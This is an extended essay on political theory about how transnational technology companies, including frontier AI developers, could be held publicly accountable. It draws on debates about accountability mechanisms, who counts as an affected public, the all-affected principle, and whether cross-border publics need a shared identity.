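# Public Accountability of Transnational Technology Companies: Shared Identity, Cross-Border Discourse and Institutions

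## What accountability is, and why companies that cross borders strain it

Accountability is a relationship in which one party may hold another to standards, find out how it has behaved, judge its conduct and penalise it for failure. Voters stand in this relationship to a government, and shareholders to the managers of their company. Accountability is public when the party being judged has power over people at large and those people judge it, directly or through others. Democracies built most of their institutions for this, such as elections, courts and parliamentary inquiries, within single states, but technology companies work across borders. A decision made in one country can change what people in many others read, how they pay or what medical advice they get, and most of those people have no vote, court or regulator with power over the company.

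The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, traces it to 1085, when William I made the property holders of England render a count of what they possessed. People now expect their rulers to answer to them, and the word can also mean openness, fairness, efficiency or good government in general. Bovens, a scholar of public administration, objects that this broad usage makes it very hard to establish whether a given official or organisation is accountable.

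### The parts of the definition

*Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) gives a narrower definition, written with cross-border power in mind. Under this definition, some actors have the right to hold others to a set of standards, to judge whether those others have met their responsibilities, and to impose sanctions if they have not. Judges also need information, which *Governance and Legitimacy* (Keohane, 2007) lists with standards and sanctions as one of three elements. Together, the two papers give a definition with five parts: standards, information, judgement, sanctions and a recognised right to judge.

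Theorists disagree about whether accountability requires sanctions. Some think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens argues that whoever gives the account must at least face possible consequences, though these may be informal and may never arrive. An ombudsman who cannot impose fines can still hold an organization to account if her findings move a parliament to act. Keohane's position is similar. He requires that the audience be able to penalize whoever gives the account, and he counts a damaged reputation as a penalty. Neither Bovens nor Keohane would call a company accountable if it only explains itself to an audience that can do nothing about the answer.

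A recognised right to judge separates accountability from coercion. Grant and Keohane require general agreement that the standards are legitimate and that the judge has the authority to apply them. A nineteenth-century state that went to war over a broken treaty constrained its enemy but did not hold it accountable in their sense. In *Accountability in World Politics*, Keohane (2006) gives the extreme case of al-Qaeda, which cannot answer to its potential victims because it shares neither values nor a moral vocabulary with them. For companies the requirement is looser than it sounds, because Grant and Keohane accept standards that campaigners and public opinion have spread without legal backing. They cite the protests against Nike's use of sweatshop contractors in the late 1990s as an example, although Nike had not necessarily broken any law. This reading is generous, because the less formal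 the recognition, the harder it is to tell a public exercising a right from a well-organised group getting its way.

Grant and Keohane argue that accountability always operates after the fact, because there must be some conduct to judge and those who hold power need room to act before they are judged. They illustrate this with the US Constitution. A presidential veto stops something from happening, so it belongs to checks and balances, a system in which bodies with different interests must cooperate before anything takes effect. Impeachment, by contrast, lets Congress judge an official for past conduct. The prospect of judgement still affects behaviour in advance, because people tend to avoid actions they expect to be penalised for. Papadopoulos (2023), in *Understanding Accountability in Democratic Governance*, makes this anticipation central to how elections discipline governments.

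Bovens, however, lists a veto among the consequences that a power-holder may face. For example, members of parliament may question a minister before she leaves for negotiations in Brussels and make her change her position. The two views are compatible if a veto counts as accountability only when it follows a judgment of the power-holder's reasons. A committee that hears the minister's reasons and finds them poor has made such a judgment, but a president who must sign every bill can veto one without asking anyone for reasons.

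Bovens classes laws, orders and financial incentives as forms of control rather than accountability, because they can steer conduct without anyone having to explain or justify it. For example, requiring a company to obtain a licence before it sells a product is control, while a hearing at which the company must explain why it ignored the licence's terms is accountability. Control supports accountability, since rules supply many of the standards that judges later apply. Where no later penalty could repair a harm, control in advance may matter more.

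Transparency is easy to confuse with accountability, partly because companies and governments often offer transparency when people ask for accountability. Publishing information does not oblige anyone to read it, question it or judge the publisher. Keohane's 2007 lecture sets three conditions for useful transparency, and a company could publish thousands of pages without meeting any of them. People must be able to get the information at reasonable cost, someone must put it together and interpret it, and it must reach accountability holders (those entitled to judge and penalise) who have a motive to use it.

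Corporate social responsibility falls short of accountability because it leaves the company to judge itself. *From Corporate Social Responsibility to Corporate Accountability and Beyond* (Zharkevich and Judge, 2010), written for the development organisation INTRAC, finds that most definitions treat it as voluntary. Companies assess their social and environmental effects, choose policies to deal with them and keep talking to the public about it. A policy brief from UNRISD, the United Nations' research institute for social development, likewise ties the corporate social responsibility movement of the 1990s to self-regulation and codes of conduct. Under such a code, the company writes the standards, chooses what information to release and decides what follows from a breach. The code may still be useful to outsiders, because a published promise gives critics something definite to hold against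 the company. If those critics can then damage its reputation or sales, the arrangement comes closer to accountability, whatever the company intended.

### Who has the right to judge

Most arguments about whether a powerful organisation is accountable are about whom it should answer to. Keohane separates internal accountability, which an organisation owes to those who gave it power or money, from external accountability, which it owes to the people its actions affect. Internally, a chief executive answers to a board, and the board to shareholders. The World Bank answers internally to the rich governments that fund it, but many people think it should also answer to poor farmers in the countries where it lends. A Bank official who calls it closely supervised and a campaigner who calls it unaccountable can therefore both be right.

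The distinction rests on two ideas about what makes power legitimate, which Grant and Keohane call the delegation model and the participation model. In the delegation model, power is legitimate because somebody entrusted it to the holder for a purpose, so those who entrusted it judge how it is used. They may treat the holder as an agent who must carry out their wishes, like an employee, or as a trustee who may use their own judgement within the duties of an office. A judge is a trustee, so she does not abuse her power when she upholds the law against the wishes of the government that appointed her. In the participation model, people should decide for themselves as far as possible and have an equal say where they must decide together, so those who live with a decision judge how power is used. They might take part directly, or back and dismiss a leader who speaks for them.

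Inside a democracy the two models rarely conflict, because elections satisfy both. Voters give a government its power and are also, for the most part, the people who live under its laws, so they act in both capacities when they vote it out. In Keohane's view, repeating this for the World Bank would require the world to be a single liberal democratic state with the Bank as one of its agencies. The farmers could then vote on the Bank's policies. He thinks this is unrealistic, not least because the states that supply the money will not give up control over it.

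When a company operates abroad, the shareholders who delegated power to its managers and the people in other countries who live with the results are separate groups, and no procedure brings them together. Grant and Keohane see little reason to expect shareholders to object to conduct that benefits the firm at other people's expense. The state that chartered the company can supervise it and take it to court. Outside that state, in Grant and Keohane's assessment, only the market and the firm's reputation hold it accountable. These are two of the seven mechanisms of accountability they identify in world politics.

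Grant and Keohane qualify that assessment elsewhere in the same article, noting that firms are subject to the laws of any state that has jurisdiction over them. When a company has staff, offices and bank accounts in a foreign country, that country's courts have something to act on. The gap they describe is widest where a company affects people in countries where it has no such presence.

Koenig-Archibugi (2010) argues in *Accountability in transnational relations* that courts do not fit either model well, since a court's right to judge defendants usually doesn't come from having delegated power to them or from having been harmed by their actions. He also doubts that accountability means something different across borders, because scholars of public administration, democratisation and international relations have separately arrived at similar definitions. If he is right, the concept applies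 unchanged across borders, but the arrangements that put it into practice at home are missing.

Keohane, in *Commentary on the Democratic Accountability of Non-Governmental Organizations*, calls accountability "not a pure good", since an organisation with too many judges may never get its work done. He and Grant suspect that the World Bank, after harsh criticism of its big dams, would avoid building even the useful ones. With companies, he worries that managers answer to too few people. Managers who attend only to their shareholders may do enormous damage, but breaking up or shrinking global firms could destroy the benefits of their size. He therefore prefers arrangements that give outsiders a voice and an early chance to warn.

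### Companies whose products travel further than their offices

A transnational technology company is controlled from one or a few jurisdictions, but its digital products or decisions affect people in many. Oil companies and car makers also operate in many countries, but usually through wells, factories and dealers that a local government can inspect or close. A software company needs much less local presence and can gain millions of users in a country where it employs nobody.

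Technology companies are also unusual in that people may be unable to refuse them. Taylor (2021), in *Public Actors Without Public Values*, describes technology firms acting on whole populations. In 2020 Google and Apple, whose operating systems run almost all the world's smartphones, built a Covid-19 contact-tracing service for health apps. A year earlier Facebook had proposed its own currency, Libra, and France's finance minister objected that a single company with more than two billion users was putting states' monetary sovereignty at stake. Taylor argues that where people can no longer disengage, it may be right to hold such firms to public-sector standards. Even if that goes too far, her point weakens one of the two mechanisms that Grant and Keohane leave to outsiders, because consumers can punish a company through the market only if they can stop using it.

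Frontier AI developers, which build general-purpose AI systems at or near the highest level of capability, are a recent and concentrated example. In December 2026 the leaders are Anthropic and OpenAI, both in San Francisco, and Google, whose laboratory Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but answers to a parent company in California. Chinese developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are some months behind. Companies in the United States and China therefore control almost all of the most capable systems, while people nearly everywhere use them or are affected by how others use them. Several of the Chinese companies also publish their models' weights, the numbers that allow anyone with suitable computers to run a copy. Once the weights are published, the developer cannot recall the model, even if a court orders it to.

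### One harm, two countries

In an invented case that combines these difficulties, a company in country A releases an AI assistant that answers questions about medicines. The company tests the assistant thoroughly in A's language but hardly at all in the language of country B, where a local firm builds it into a popular phone app. For several months the assistant gives the wrong dose for a common fever medicine, and several hundred children in B fall ill.

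The standard for judging the company could come from several places. Legislators in A wrote their safety law for products sold in A. B has strict rules on medical advice, but they apply to pharmacists and doctors. The company's terms of use forbid relying on the assistant for treatment, but that standard suits the company and few parents have read it. The framework on business and human rights before the United Nations Human Rights Council is more general, and says companies should act with due diligence to avoid infringing on the rights of others. It fits the case well, but does not by itself give the parents anyone who could punish a breach.

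Learning of the harm is no easier. Doctors in B see the sick children but not the assistant's answers, and the company stores the answers but employs almost nobody who can read them. The company's safety report is in A's language and gives an average error rate across all users, so it is no use to the parents. They must also show that the advice caused the illness, which Papadopoulos identifies as a standing problem for anyone who claims a right to judge because they are affected. The local firm blames the company, and the company blames the way the local firm set up the app, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands.

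Several bodies could judge the company, though each has a limitation. The regulator in A has authority over the company, but it answers to a government whose voters' children are well. Grant and Keohane warn that democracies, too, are biased against non-citizens. A court in B has good reason to take the case and can summon the local firm, but whether it can summon the company depends on B's law and on what the company owns there. Journalists in B can reach a verdict in a week, but they publish in a language that the company's customers and shareholders do not read.

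B's court may order the company to pay, but if the company has no assets in B, the order's effect depends on whether courts in A enforce it. B's government could block the assistant, but this would immediately disrupt clinics that depend on it for other things, and would barely affect the company if B is a small market. Shareholders would probably act if the story threatened sales in A. Had the children lived in A, their parents could have voted, sued and drawn press coverage in the same country where the company has its managers, money and regulator.

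Much therefore depends on whether people in A see the children in B as their concern, whether the story and the argument about it travel from one country to the other, and whether an institution can turn the resulting judgment into a penalty the company has to bear. Political theorists have treated each of these as a condition for holding power to account internationally: a shared identity, debate across borders, and institutions able to act on its conclusions.

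## What a public is, and who belongs to it

The parents in country B have a grievance against a company in country A, but it is unclear whether they belong to any group with the right to judge it. In a democracy, that group is the public. Theorists disagree about what makes a large number of people a public. Some think it is enough that the same events affect them, while others think they must talk to one another and see themselves as a group. On the first view, a public can span many countries even if its members have never met, but on the second, very few publics cross a border.

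### Two definitions of a public

In *The public and its problems*, the American philosopher John Dewey (1927) defined a public as everyone affected so seriously by the indirect consequences of other people's dealings that somebody needs to look after those consequences systematically. A conversation is private if only the two people talking gain or lose by it. If they are merchants planning to corner a market, it becomes a public matter because it affects many people who took no part in it. Dewey also gave the example of the blood feud. An injury was once the business of the two parties alone, but friends and relatives joined in and the quarrel could last for generations. When people recognised how far the harm had spread, they set up rules of settlement and chose people to enforce them.

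Dewey argues that when a business corporation affects many people outside itself, those people form a public, which tries to organise itself to oversee the corporation. His definition of a public does not depend on nationality. He was writing after the First World War, which had shown that the acts of a few people could harm others on every continent while no political organisation included all the countries involved.

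A public of this kind can exist without its members knowing it. Dewey observes that people feel many consequences without perceiving them, because they cannot trace them to their source. American farmers, for example, borrowed to expand while the First World War kept food prices high, and were left with the debts when impoverished countries stopped buying. They understood little of the forces that had ruined them. Dewey thinks a public can organise only once its members perceive the consequences and can design agencies to control them. The parents in B have not reached that point as long as they blame the fever for harm caused by the wrong dose.

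In his 2007 lecture, Keohane says that a public exists only where people are in touch with one another and believe they ought to make decisions as a group. A campaign group in A that wants the assistant withdrawn would qualify, even if no member's child ever took the drug. Parents who have never heard of one another are not a public in this sense, however many of their children fell ill, and neither are the app's users, who may never have exchanged a word.

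Dewey's definition is the better guide to whose complaint deserves a hearing, since people should not lose a claim merely because they have failed to find one another. But Dewey does not say who judges when consequences are serious enough to need attention, and a company will seldom agree about this with the people it has harmed. Keohane's definition is the better guide to whether anyone will press the complaint, but a group may believe it is entitled to decide when nobody else has reason to agree.

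### Why the world as a whole lacks one

Grant and Keohane argue that the world has no public in either a juridical or a sociological sense. A juridical public is a body of people whom legal institutions define and authorise to act, as a country's electoral law defines its voters. No institution does this for humanity. A sociological public depends on how people think and communicate, and only a very small minority identify and communicate with others globally or follow world events closely. Grant and Keohane cite 1990s surveys in 70 countries in which 15 per cent of respondents identified primarily with their continent or the world, 38 per cent with their nation, and 47 per cent with their locality or region.

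A group can be a public in the sociological sense but not the legal sense, or the reverse. A nation without a state may argue daily about its common future but have no legal body that can settle anything, while a new state may have a complete electoral roll but citizens who feel they have nothing in common. For a technology company, the lack of a legal public means that no authority can confirm that someone in B has standing to judge a firm in A, and the lack of a sociological public means that few people would use that standing if they had it.

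In a democracy, people abuse power when they use it for private ends against the public's interest, and the public may punish them for it. Across borders, Grant and Keohane find only fragments of a public, formed around issues such as human rights and the environment. The members of these groups do not represent the world's people and are rarely the people a given firm affects.

Grant and Keohane therefore look for forms of accountability that don't require a global public. An international body might treat the people subject to one of its rules as "those affected" and let them comment on a draft, as American agencies do. The International Criminal Court can punish officials without any public participation.

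### Accountability to somebody, and accountability to the public

In *Public Accountability and the Public Sphere of International Governance* (2008), a working paper that became a journal article in 2010, Jens Steffek criticises approaches like this. He argues that scholars have stretched the term "public accountability" to cover answering to national governments, courts, markets and fellow officials, and that citizens have almost dropped out of it. He notes that the public appears in Grant and Keohane's list of seven mechanisms only as a "diffuse public", which shares even the power to damage reputations with peer organisations.

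Steffek blames habits of thought borrowed from business and economics. One is talking about stakeholders, a management term for parties with an interest in a firm. The term implies that somebody can list in advance who is affected, and the organisation that draws up the list can leave people out. Another is using principal-agent theory, which economists developed to describe a person who hires another to do a job. Unlike an employer, a voter chooses between two or three parties that differ on hundreds of issues and cannot punish one decision separately. When scholars apply the theory to an international body, they treat the governments that set it up as its main principals and citizens as outsiders, alongside lobby groups and firms.

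He values courts and ombudsmen but notes that they hear one citizen or one company at a time, and only about unlawful conduct or bad administration. A court can decide whether a technology company broke its contract with a customer, but it is not the place for a society to argue over whether the company should be building a given product at all.

Steffek therefore wants to reserve the term for power-holders answering critical questions and comments from the public sphere, meaning the media, associations and forums where people form opinions about those in power. The usual penalty is a damaged reputation, which he calls a soft sanction and thinks works best when elections or courts back it. To show that it can work across borders, he cites the 1999 resignation of Jacques Santer's European Commission, after media throughout Europe had debated allegations of nepotism and corruption in similar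 terms, and Paul Wolfowitz's 2007 resignation as president of the World Bank. Both men owed their posts to governments that had to defend them in public, so neither case shows that bad publicity alone would move a company.

Steffek writes about public institutions and treats corporate management as a separate field because public authorities, unlike firms, make binding decisions for everyone. Applying his argument to a technology company requires a further claim like Taylor's, that some firms have a similar power over people who cannot refuse their products. If that is right, a company may answer fully to its auditors, its shareholders and any customer who sues, and still not be publicly accountable.

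His definition also relies on the idea of citizens. It is clear enough which citizens he means when the power-holder is a national government, but not when it is a company with users in a hundred countries.

### The boundary problem

Democratic theorists call the question of who belongs to a public the boundary problem. A group cannot settle its own membership by vote, because someone must first decide who may take part in that vote. Theorists have proposed two main answers. The all-affected principle holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, while the all-subjected principle holds that everyone a rule binds or coerces should have a say in it.

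In *No Global Demos, No Global Democracy?*, Valentini sets out a case for the all-subjected principle, which gives everyone who must obey a law a say in making it. She starts from the idea that democracy expresses equal respect for people as agents who run their own lives. Someone who must obey a law she had no part in making lives under another person's will, and a share in making the law partly restores her independence. Valentini adds that the principle should cover everyone a state in fact coerces, whether or not it recognises them as its legal subjects. Otherwise a government could refuse refugees any legal status, use force against them and owe them no say.

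A nuclear power station built near a border shows why many theorists want to go further. The state that licenses it gives no orders to the people on the other side, yet an accident could destroy the lives they had planned. If the same state makes its own citizens wear seat belts, that law is coercive but barely affects how they live. If democracy matters because people should direct their own lives, the neighbours abroad have a stronger claim to be heard than the drivers at home, and the all-affected principle includes those neighbours.

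Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace the idea to a maxim in the Roman emperor Justinian's law code and credit its modern form to the political scientist Robert Dahl. Dahl was writing about governments, but many theorists now apply the idea to companies and even to individuals. Fung and Gray illustrate this with Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet, giving some places a milder climate and others worse storms. Fung and Gray ask whether people in the places harmed should have a say even if Americans, who might gain, fully supported him.

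The principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it is hard to limit. Grant and Keohane point out that if being affected were enough, anyone who buys petrol could claim a part in the deliberations of OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries, and anyone affected by world interest rates in those of the US Federal Reserve. Dahl had a friend in Latin America who suggested, half seriously, that his people should vote in American elections. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined four men who all want to marry the same woman, and none of them has a right to vote on her decision, though it will affect each of them deeply.

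Valentini replies by narrowing the principle. Only important interests count, so a resident cannot demand a vote just because the council has closed a street and made his walk into town a few hundred metres longer. The decision must also be of a kind that people may properly make together. This excludes marriage, which is a matter of personal freedom, and slavery, which equal respect forbids even if a majority wants it.

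These limits exclude Nozick's suitors more easily than they exclude OPEC's customers. A high fuel price is a nuisance to a well-paid commuter, but it may stop a farmer with a diesel pump from watering her crops, so some fuel buyers still have a claim to a say. This sounds less absurd if a say can be less than a vote. For Fung and Gray, a say can be the right to speak at a hearing, representation by a union, or a legal duty on the decision-maker to review the effects on outsiders.

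A further problem is that the list of people affected may depend on the outcome. Building a road affects the households along the route, while deciding against it disappoints the drivers who would have used it. Nobody can list the people affected until the council has decided, and by then it is too late to give them a vote. Valentini avoids this problem by counting everyone who would fare differently under any of the options. The philosopher Robert Goodin reaches much the same result by counting everyone whom a decision might affect. Fung and Gray report his view as meaning that, in practice, everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might affect them.

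*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that Goodin's expansive reading of the principle is the only coherent one, and that on this reading the principle cannot do its original job of drawing boundaries between decision-making groups. That is a serious objection to using the principle to decide who can vote. It matters less for the more modest use that Fung and Gray describe, as an early warning. When a decision harms people's important interests and they have no influence over it, there is something to investigate, even if the remedy is a legal right rather than a vote.

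Theorists have also extended the all-subjected principle across national borders, though it may seem to keep decisions within them. Arash Abizadeh argues that border controls coerce everyone they might keep out, so foreigners should have a say in them. Valentini accepts this argument. David Miller answers that a closed border only prevents people from doing something, without forcing them to do anything in particular. Valentini finds the distinction unclear, because blocking all of someone's options but one amounts to forcing that option on her. In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) conclude that even the best account of what it is to be subject to a law leaves serious difficulties. They suggest treating the all-subjected principle as part of the all-affected principle, and supplementing it with the rest of that principle.

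### Who ought to belong, and who could act together

Both principles are about who ought to have a say, which is a separate question from whether those people could make decisions together. Valentini distinguishes the two questions by using two senses of "demos", the body of people entitled to rule themselves together. In the compositional sense, a demos is the people who ought to be included. In the performative sense, which she takes from Christian List and Koenig-Archibugi, it is a group able to function as a democratic body, whether or not it yet has the institutions to do so.

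A group meets the performative test if it can hold coherent collective views, such as a wish to build a power station, and its members' attitudes fit together well enough. Valentini takes the second requirement to mean that members have some common interests, shared principles and mutual trust. Members may disagree, since they can settle disagreements by voting, but those who lose a vote will accept the result only if they trust the winners to respect their basic rights.

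Dewey's public is close to a demos in the compositional sense, because people belong to it through what happens to them, while Keohane's definition is closer to the performative sense. The distinction separates two complaints in Grant and Keohane, since their example of the petrol buyers concerns who should be included and the survey figures bear on whether the people of the world could act as one group. Valentini concludes that on some issues, such as climate change, everyone on earth belongs to a single demos in the compositional sense, but that humanity is not yet a demos in the performative sense. Scholars disagree about whether this rules out global democracy.

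### One AI developer, several circles

Suppose a company in country A trains a general-purpose AI model and sells it in a hundred countries. At least five groups of people outside its management and shareholders might claim a say in what it does. They differ in whether they must follow the company's rules and in what they stand to lose.

| Group | Does the company set rules for them? | What important interests are at stake? |
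|---|---|---|
| Users | Yes, through terms of use that it enforces by closing accounts | Work, study or health, for those who rely on the model |
| Non-users whose writing or pictures the company collected for training | No | Income or privacy for some, very little for many |
| Data workers, who label examples and rate the model's answers | Yes, directly or through a contractor | Pay, and mental health if they sort violent material |
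| Neighbours of its data centres | No | Water, noise and electricity bills |
| People exposed to misuse, such as fraud with a cloned voice | No | Savings, safety or reputation, for those it happens to |

In its strict legal form, the all-subjected principle gives none of these people a claim on the company, because a company does not make law. It does give people a claim to help make the laws that govern the company, but only if those laws bind them. A's safety law binds the company and anyone else who does business in A, so the company's managers may vote on it if they are citizens of A, but the parents in B may not.

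A looser version would treat a company's rules like laws if the company can penalise people for breaking them. Users and data workers would then have a say, but the other three groups would not. One could object, much as Miller does about borders, that a company that closes an account only stops providing a service and forces nobody to do anything. This objection is fair when the user can switch to a rival model the same afternoon, but much weaker when the user is a clinic that has built its records system around the model and cannot replace it for a year.

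Under the all-affected principle, all five groups have a claim, but on different decisions. A data centre's location affects its neighbours, the choice of training images affects illustrators, and the release of a voice-cloning feature affects anyone a fraudster might phone. The company would therefore have several overlapping publics. Dahl was troubled by the same pattern in cities, where one person may have a stake in the schools but none in a zoning dispute. Fung and Gray are less concerned, since parents already have a special voice in their own children's school. Dewey, writing about the 1920s, thought there were already too many publics, with little to hold them together.

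Giving a group a say does not make every outcome acceptable. Carens (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle and Immigration*, makes this point about temporary migrants, who often agree to work abroad with few rights because their alternatives are worse. He argues that some options should be ruled out, whoever takes part in the decision, and that "desperate people will agree to almost anything". Likewise, if data workers vote to accept a contract that pays a little more for sorting violent images but offers no psychological support, their consent reflects how few other jobs they have and does not make the terms fair.

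Some theorists would give each person a say in proportion to his or her stake, so that a person's share of the vote is that stake divided by the sum of everyone's stakes. Valentini takes this idea from the philosophers Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey and uses it to answer an objection from Thomas Christiano. Christiano argues that equal votes are fair only among people whose stakes are roughly equal over time, as they are among fellow citizens but not across the world. Rising seas threaten people in the Maldives far more than people in Britain, so giving both the same vote on climate policy would be unfair. If votes are proportional, unequal stakes are no longer a reason to exclude anyone.

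Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a new data centre would make the model slightly faster for 100 million users, each with a stake of 1, but would drain the wells of 5,000 neighbours, each with a stake of 1,000. With one vote each, the neighbours would have about 0.005 per cent of the total. With votes weighted by stake, their share would rise almost a thousandfold, to just under 5 per cent (5 million out of 105 million), but they would still lose.

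The neighbours do better under Valentini's requirement that an interest be important. A slightly faster answer is too small a benefit to qualify, so the users have no say. The decision then lies with the neighbours and anyone else who has something serious at stake, such as the town that would get the data centre instead. Whoever decides which interests are important will affect the result more than whoever calculates the weights. Someone who thinks many small benefits can outweigh a few large losses will object that the users should have won. If that objection holds, the neighbours need a right to their water that no vote can remove.

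Stakes are also hard to measure, and people will disagree about them. Valentini replies that equal voting requires a similar judgement, that everyone's stakes are roughly equal. She adds that some cases are beyond reasonable dispute, and suggests equal votes for the rest. With an AI developer, much depends on how stakes are measured. If they are measured in money, an investor with a billion dollars in the company may outweigh a whole town, which resembles Dahl's worry that people who pay more tax might claim more votes. A resident who loses her well has more at stake than an investor who loses a dividend if the measure is how far a decision limits a person's ability to run her own life.

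People exposed to misuse fit this scheme badly. Before the company releases its voice-cloning feature, hundreds of millions of people each face a very small risk of fraud. If stakes reflect that risk, each of them has only a trivial say. A year later, particular people have lost their savings. It is too late for them to vote on the release, but not too late to hold the company accountable for it. Identifying who is affected is also no longer circular, because the company has made its decision and the harm has happened. The victims still have to find out that the voice on the telephone came from this company's model, and few of them could do so alone.

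These groups also differ in how easily they could act together. The neighbours of a data centre may share a local council and a newspaper, and data workers employed by the same contractor can find one another. Users have a product in common, but most have no way to reach each other and little reason to try. The fraud victims may have the most serious complaint, but they live in dozens of countries, speak different languages, and mostly do not know that the others exist.

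## Shared identity: whether it is needed, and whether it exists

Suppose a charity traces the victims of the voice-cloning fraud in forty countries and puts them in touch. They now know they have the same complaint against the same company, but some want compensation, some want the company to withdraw the feature, and some want to keep it because a disabled relative uses it to speak. They would have to settle on one demand, and those who lost the argument would have to accept it. Several political theorists doubt that strangers from forty countries could do this, because such strangers do not feel that they belong together.

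The doubt rests on an argument with four steps:

1. People can judge power together only if they trust one another, accept decisions that go against them, and bear costs for one another.
2. They will do this only if they share an identity, which means that they think of themselves as one "we".
3. Apart from a few small groups, nobody shares an identity of that kind across borders.
4. Therefore no cross-border public can hold a powerful organisation to account.

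The theorists who defend most of this argument write about democracy, and not all of them would accept its conclusion about accountability. Grant and Keohane, for instance, deny that a global public exists but look for forms of accountability that do not require one. The conclusion may be false even if the claims about trust and identity are true.

### The case for a common identity

Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, treats solidarity as essential to democracy because no democracy can force everyone to obey every law. It relies on people complying with laws they dislike, out of respect for fellow citizens who do the same when they lose. Solidarity also makes the winners hesitate to push through a policy that would divide the country.

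Miller adds that losing is easier to accept when more votes will follow. The minority usually gets nothing from a single decision, but over a long series of decisions on different subjects each person can expect to win more often than not. This works only if the same people decide together for years and no bloc wins every time. The fraud victims would be deciding once, about one company, so those who lost would have no later vote they might win.

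The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka puts more weight on sacrifice. He thinks history shows that people make sacrifices for others only when they see them as "one of us" and trust them to do the same in return. He also thinks debate requires a language that everyone understands and trust that opponents will consider one's interests. Brock (2011) sets out this argument in *Global Governance* to answer it.

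Kymlicka accepts that members of Greenpeace or Amnesty International have a real identity that crosses borders, but he thinks it is too narrow for democracy. Greenpeace members will make sacrifices for the environment in other countries, but their membership gives them no reason to make sacrifices for an ethnic minority that claims a right to practices that damage the environment. Privacy campaigners and child-protection campaigners also work across many countries, and they often disagree about whether a messaging company should scan private messages for images of child abuse. Belonging to one of these movements does not give a campaigner a reason to accept a decision that favours the other.

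A cross-border identity should be easiest to find in Europe, where states have had common institutions for decades. In 1995 Dieter Grimm, then a judge on Germany's Constitutional Court, argued that the European Union had no public or political debate of its own, largely because it had no common language. In *Integration durch Verfassung*, a lecture given in Berlin, Grimm (2004) said he thought the Union's plan for a constitution owed much to the hope that it would give citizens a European identity, and he warned that constitutions do not do this automatically.

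Keohane builds identity into his definition of a public, whose members must share "a sense of common destiny". In *Nominal Democracy?* (2015) he argued that global institutions could at present be democratic only in name. *Real not Nominal Global Democracy*, Kuyper and Dryzek's reply in the same journal, lists his reasons, two of which concern identity. The first is that nation-states have used nationalism and hostility to outsiders to make people put the common good above their own short-term gain, and the world has no equivalent. The second is that the world lacks the symbols and emotions that people attach to their nations. Keohane does not reject global democracy as a distant hope, but he thinks its preconditions must be met first.

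### Fate, values, concern and identity

People can share a fate, values or concern without sharing an identity. They share a fate when the same events or decisions shape their lives, whether or not they know it. They share values when they judge conduct by the same standards, and concern when they care what happens to one another. They share an identity only when they also think of themselves as members of one group.

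The case of the medicine assistant shows that people can share a fate and values, and feel concern for one another, without sharing an identity. Parents in A and B who use the same assistant share a fate, because an error in the model could harm any of their children. They almost certainly share the value that nobody should sell advice that poisons a child. A doctor in A who reads about the sick children and writes to her regulator is showing concern for them, even if she never thinks of parents in A and B as "we".

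The British theorist David Held argued that cross-border problems create "overlapping communities of fate". Kymlicka objected that people belong to the same community of fate only if they care about each other's fate and want to share it. Held was describing people affected by the same forces, while Kymlicka was describing people who respond to those forces as a group, so both can be right about the same case.

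Theorists who start from shared effects and theorists who start from identity recommend opposite remedies. In *Can there be a global demos?*, List and Koenig-Archibugi (2009) observe that the first group wants policies that spread a sense of belonging as far as the effects reach, while the second would rather shrink the effects by strengthening national control and limiting economic dependence. Neither remedy always works. A government can block a foreign app, though this hurts the people who use it, but it can do little about an AI model whose weights its citizens have already downloaded.

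### Whether trust needs a common identity

Brock accepts that a common identity may help people deliberate, but denies that it is necessary. She thinks it is often enough for people to understand their common problems, be committed to solving them, and share enough values. Her examples are the international postal system and the Y2K problem, the fear that computers would fail when the date changed to 2000. Countries dealt with both without a common identity.

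These examples don't fully answer Kymlicka, because almost everyone gained from a working postal service and nobody had to accept a serious loss for a stranger's sake. Brock says that people will find the motivation to make sacrifices if the problem is urgent, they share enough values and their leaders are good enough, and that national politics depends on the same conditions. Her prediction may be right, but governments have often failed to act on urgent problems whose victims lived elsewhere.

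Brock is more convincing when she points out how little Kymlicka requires of a national identity. He says citizens need a common language and history, common institutions, and a sense that their future depends on those institutions. They may differ in ethnicity, religion and their idea of a good life. Brock replies that much of this already exists between countries, which have a long common history and take part in the same trade, transport and diplomacy. Language is not a decisive barrier either, since multilingual states have to build an identity across their languages. Still, few people feel much loyalty to the international postal system, so taking part in common institutions is not enough to make people identify with one another.

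Kuyper and Dryzek object that Keohane reverses the historical order. States generally came before nations, and building a national identity was one of the tasks of a new state. They also note that democracy can work in countries with several nations, languages or ethnic groups, such as India, Canada, South Africa and the United Kingdom. India, with more than a billion people and many languages, is a stronger counterexample to the view that democracy needs a common language than Switzerland or Finland, which are small and have only a few languages to manage.

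But each of these countries had a government that could tax, teach and police its people while their loyalty to it formed, and the users of a technology company have no comparable government. The examples therefore show that people with different cultures can come to trust one another under common institutions, but they give little evidence about whether trust can grow without them.

Valentini doubts that national solidarity is as strong as the argument assumes. Modern democracies are so large that few people feel a strong bond with all their fellow citizens, and a Spaniard who lost his job in the financial crisis may feel closer to a jobless American than to a rich Spanish banker. Yet the banker's taxes help to pay the Spaniard's unemployment benefit, while the American pays nothing towards it. Sympathy extends across the border in this example, but the willingness or obligation to bear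 costs does not. The example therefore supports Kymlicka's point about sacrifice as much as it undermines his point about identity.

Another answer, associated with the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, is constitutional patriotism, the view that citizens with different cultures can be loyal to the principles of a shared constitution. *Idea of Thick Constitutional Patriotism and Its Implications* raises the difficulty of how abstract moral principles could hold a community together as well as the memory of common sacrifice does. In *Why Europe Needs a Constitution*, Habermas relies on more than principles. He argues that Europeans will not form a political union for its economic benefits unless they are also attached to a particular way of life. For western Europeans he has in mind the welfare state, which draws on the workers' movement and Christian social teaching.

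This brings Habermas closer to Kymlicka than his reputation suggests. The attachment he describes belongs to one region with its own history, and it would not extend to a company's users in Brazil or Indonesia. But he also says Europeans distrust one another partly because they cannot see how the Union makes decisions and have no chance to take part in them. If this is right, better information might create some trust between people in different countries without changing how they see themselves.

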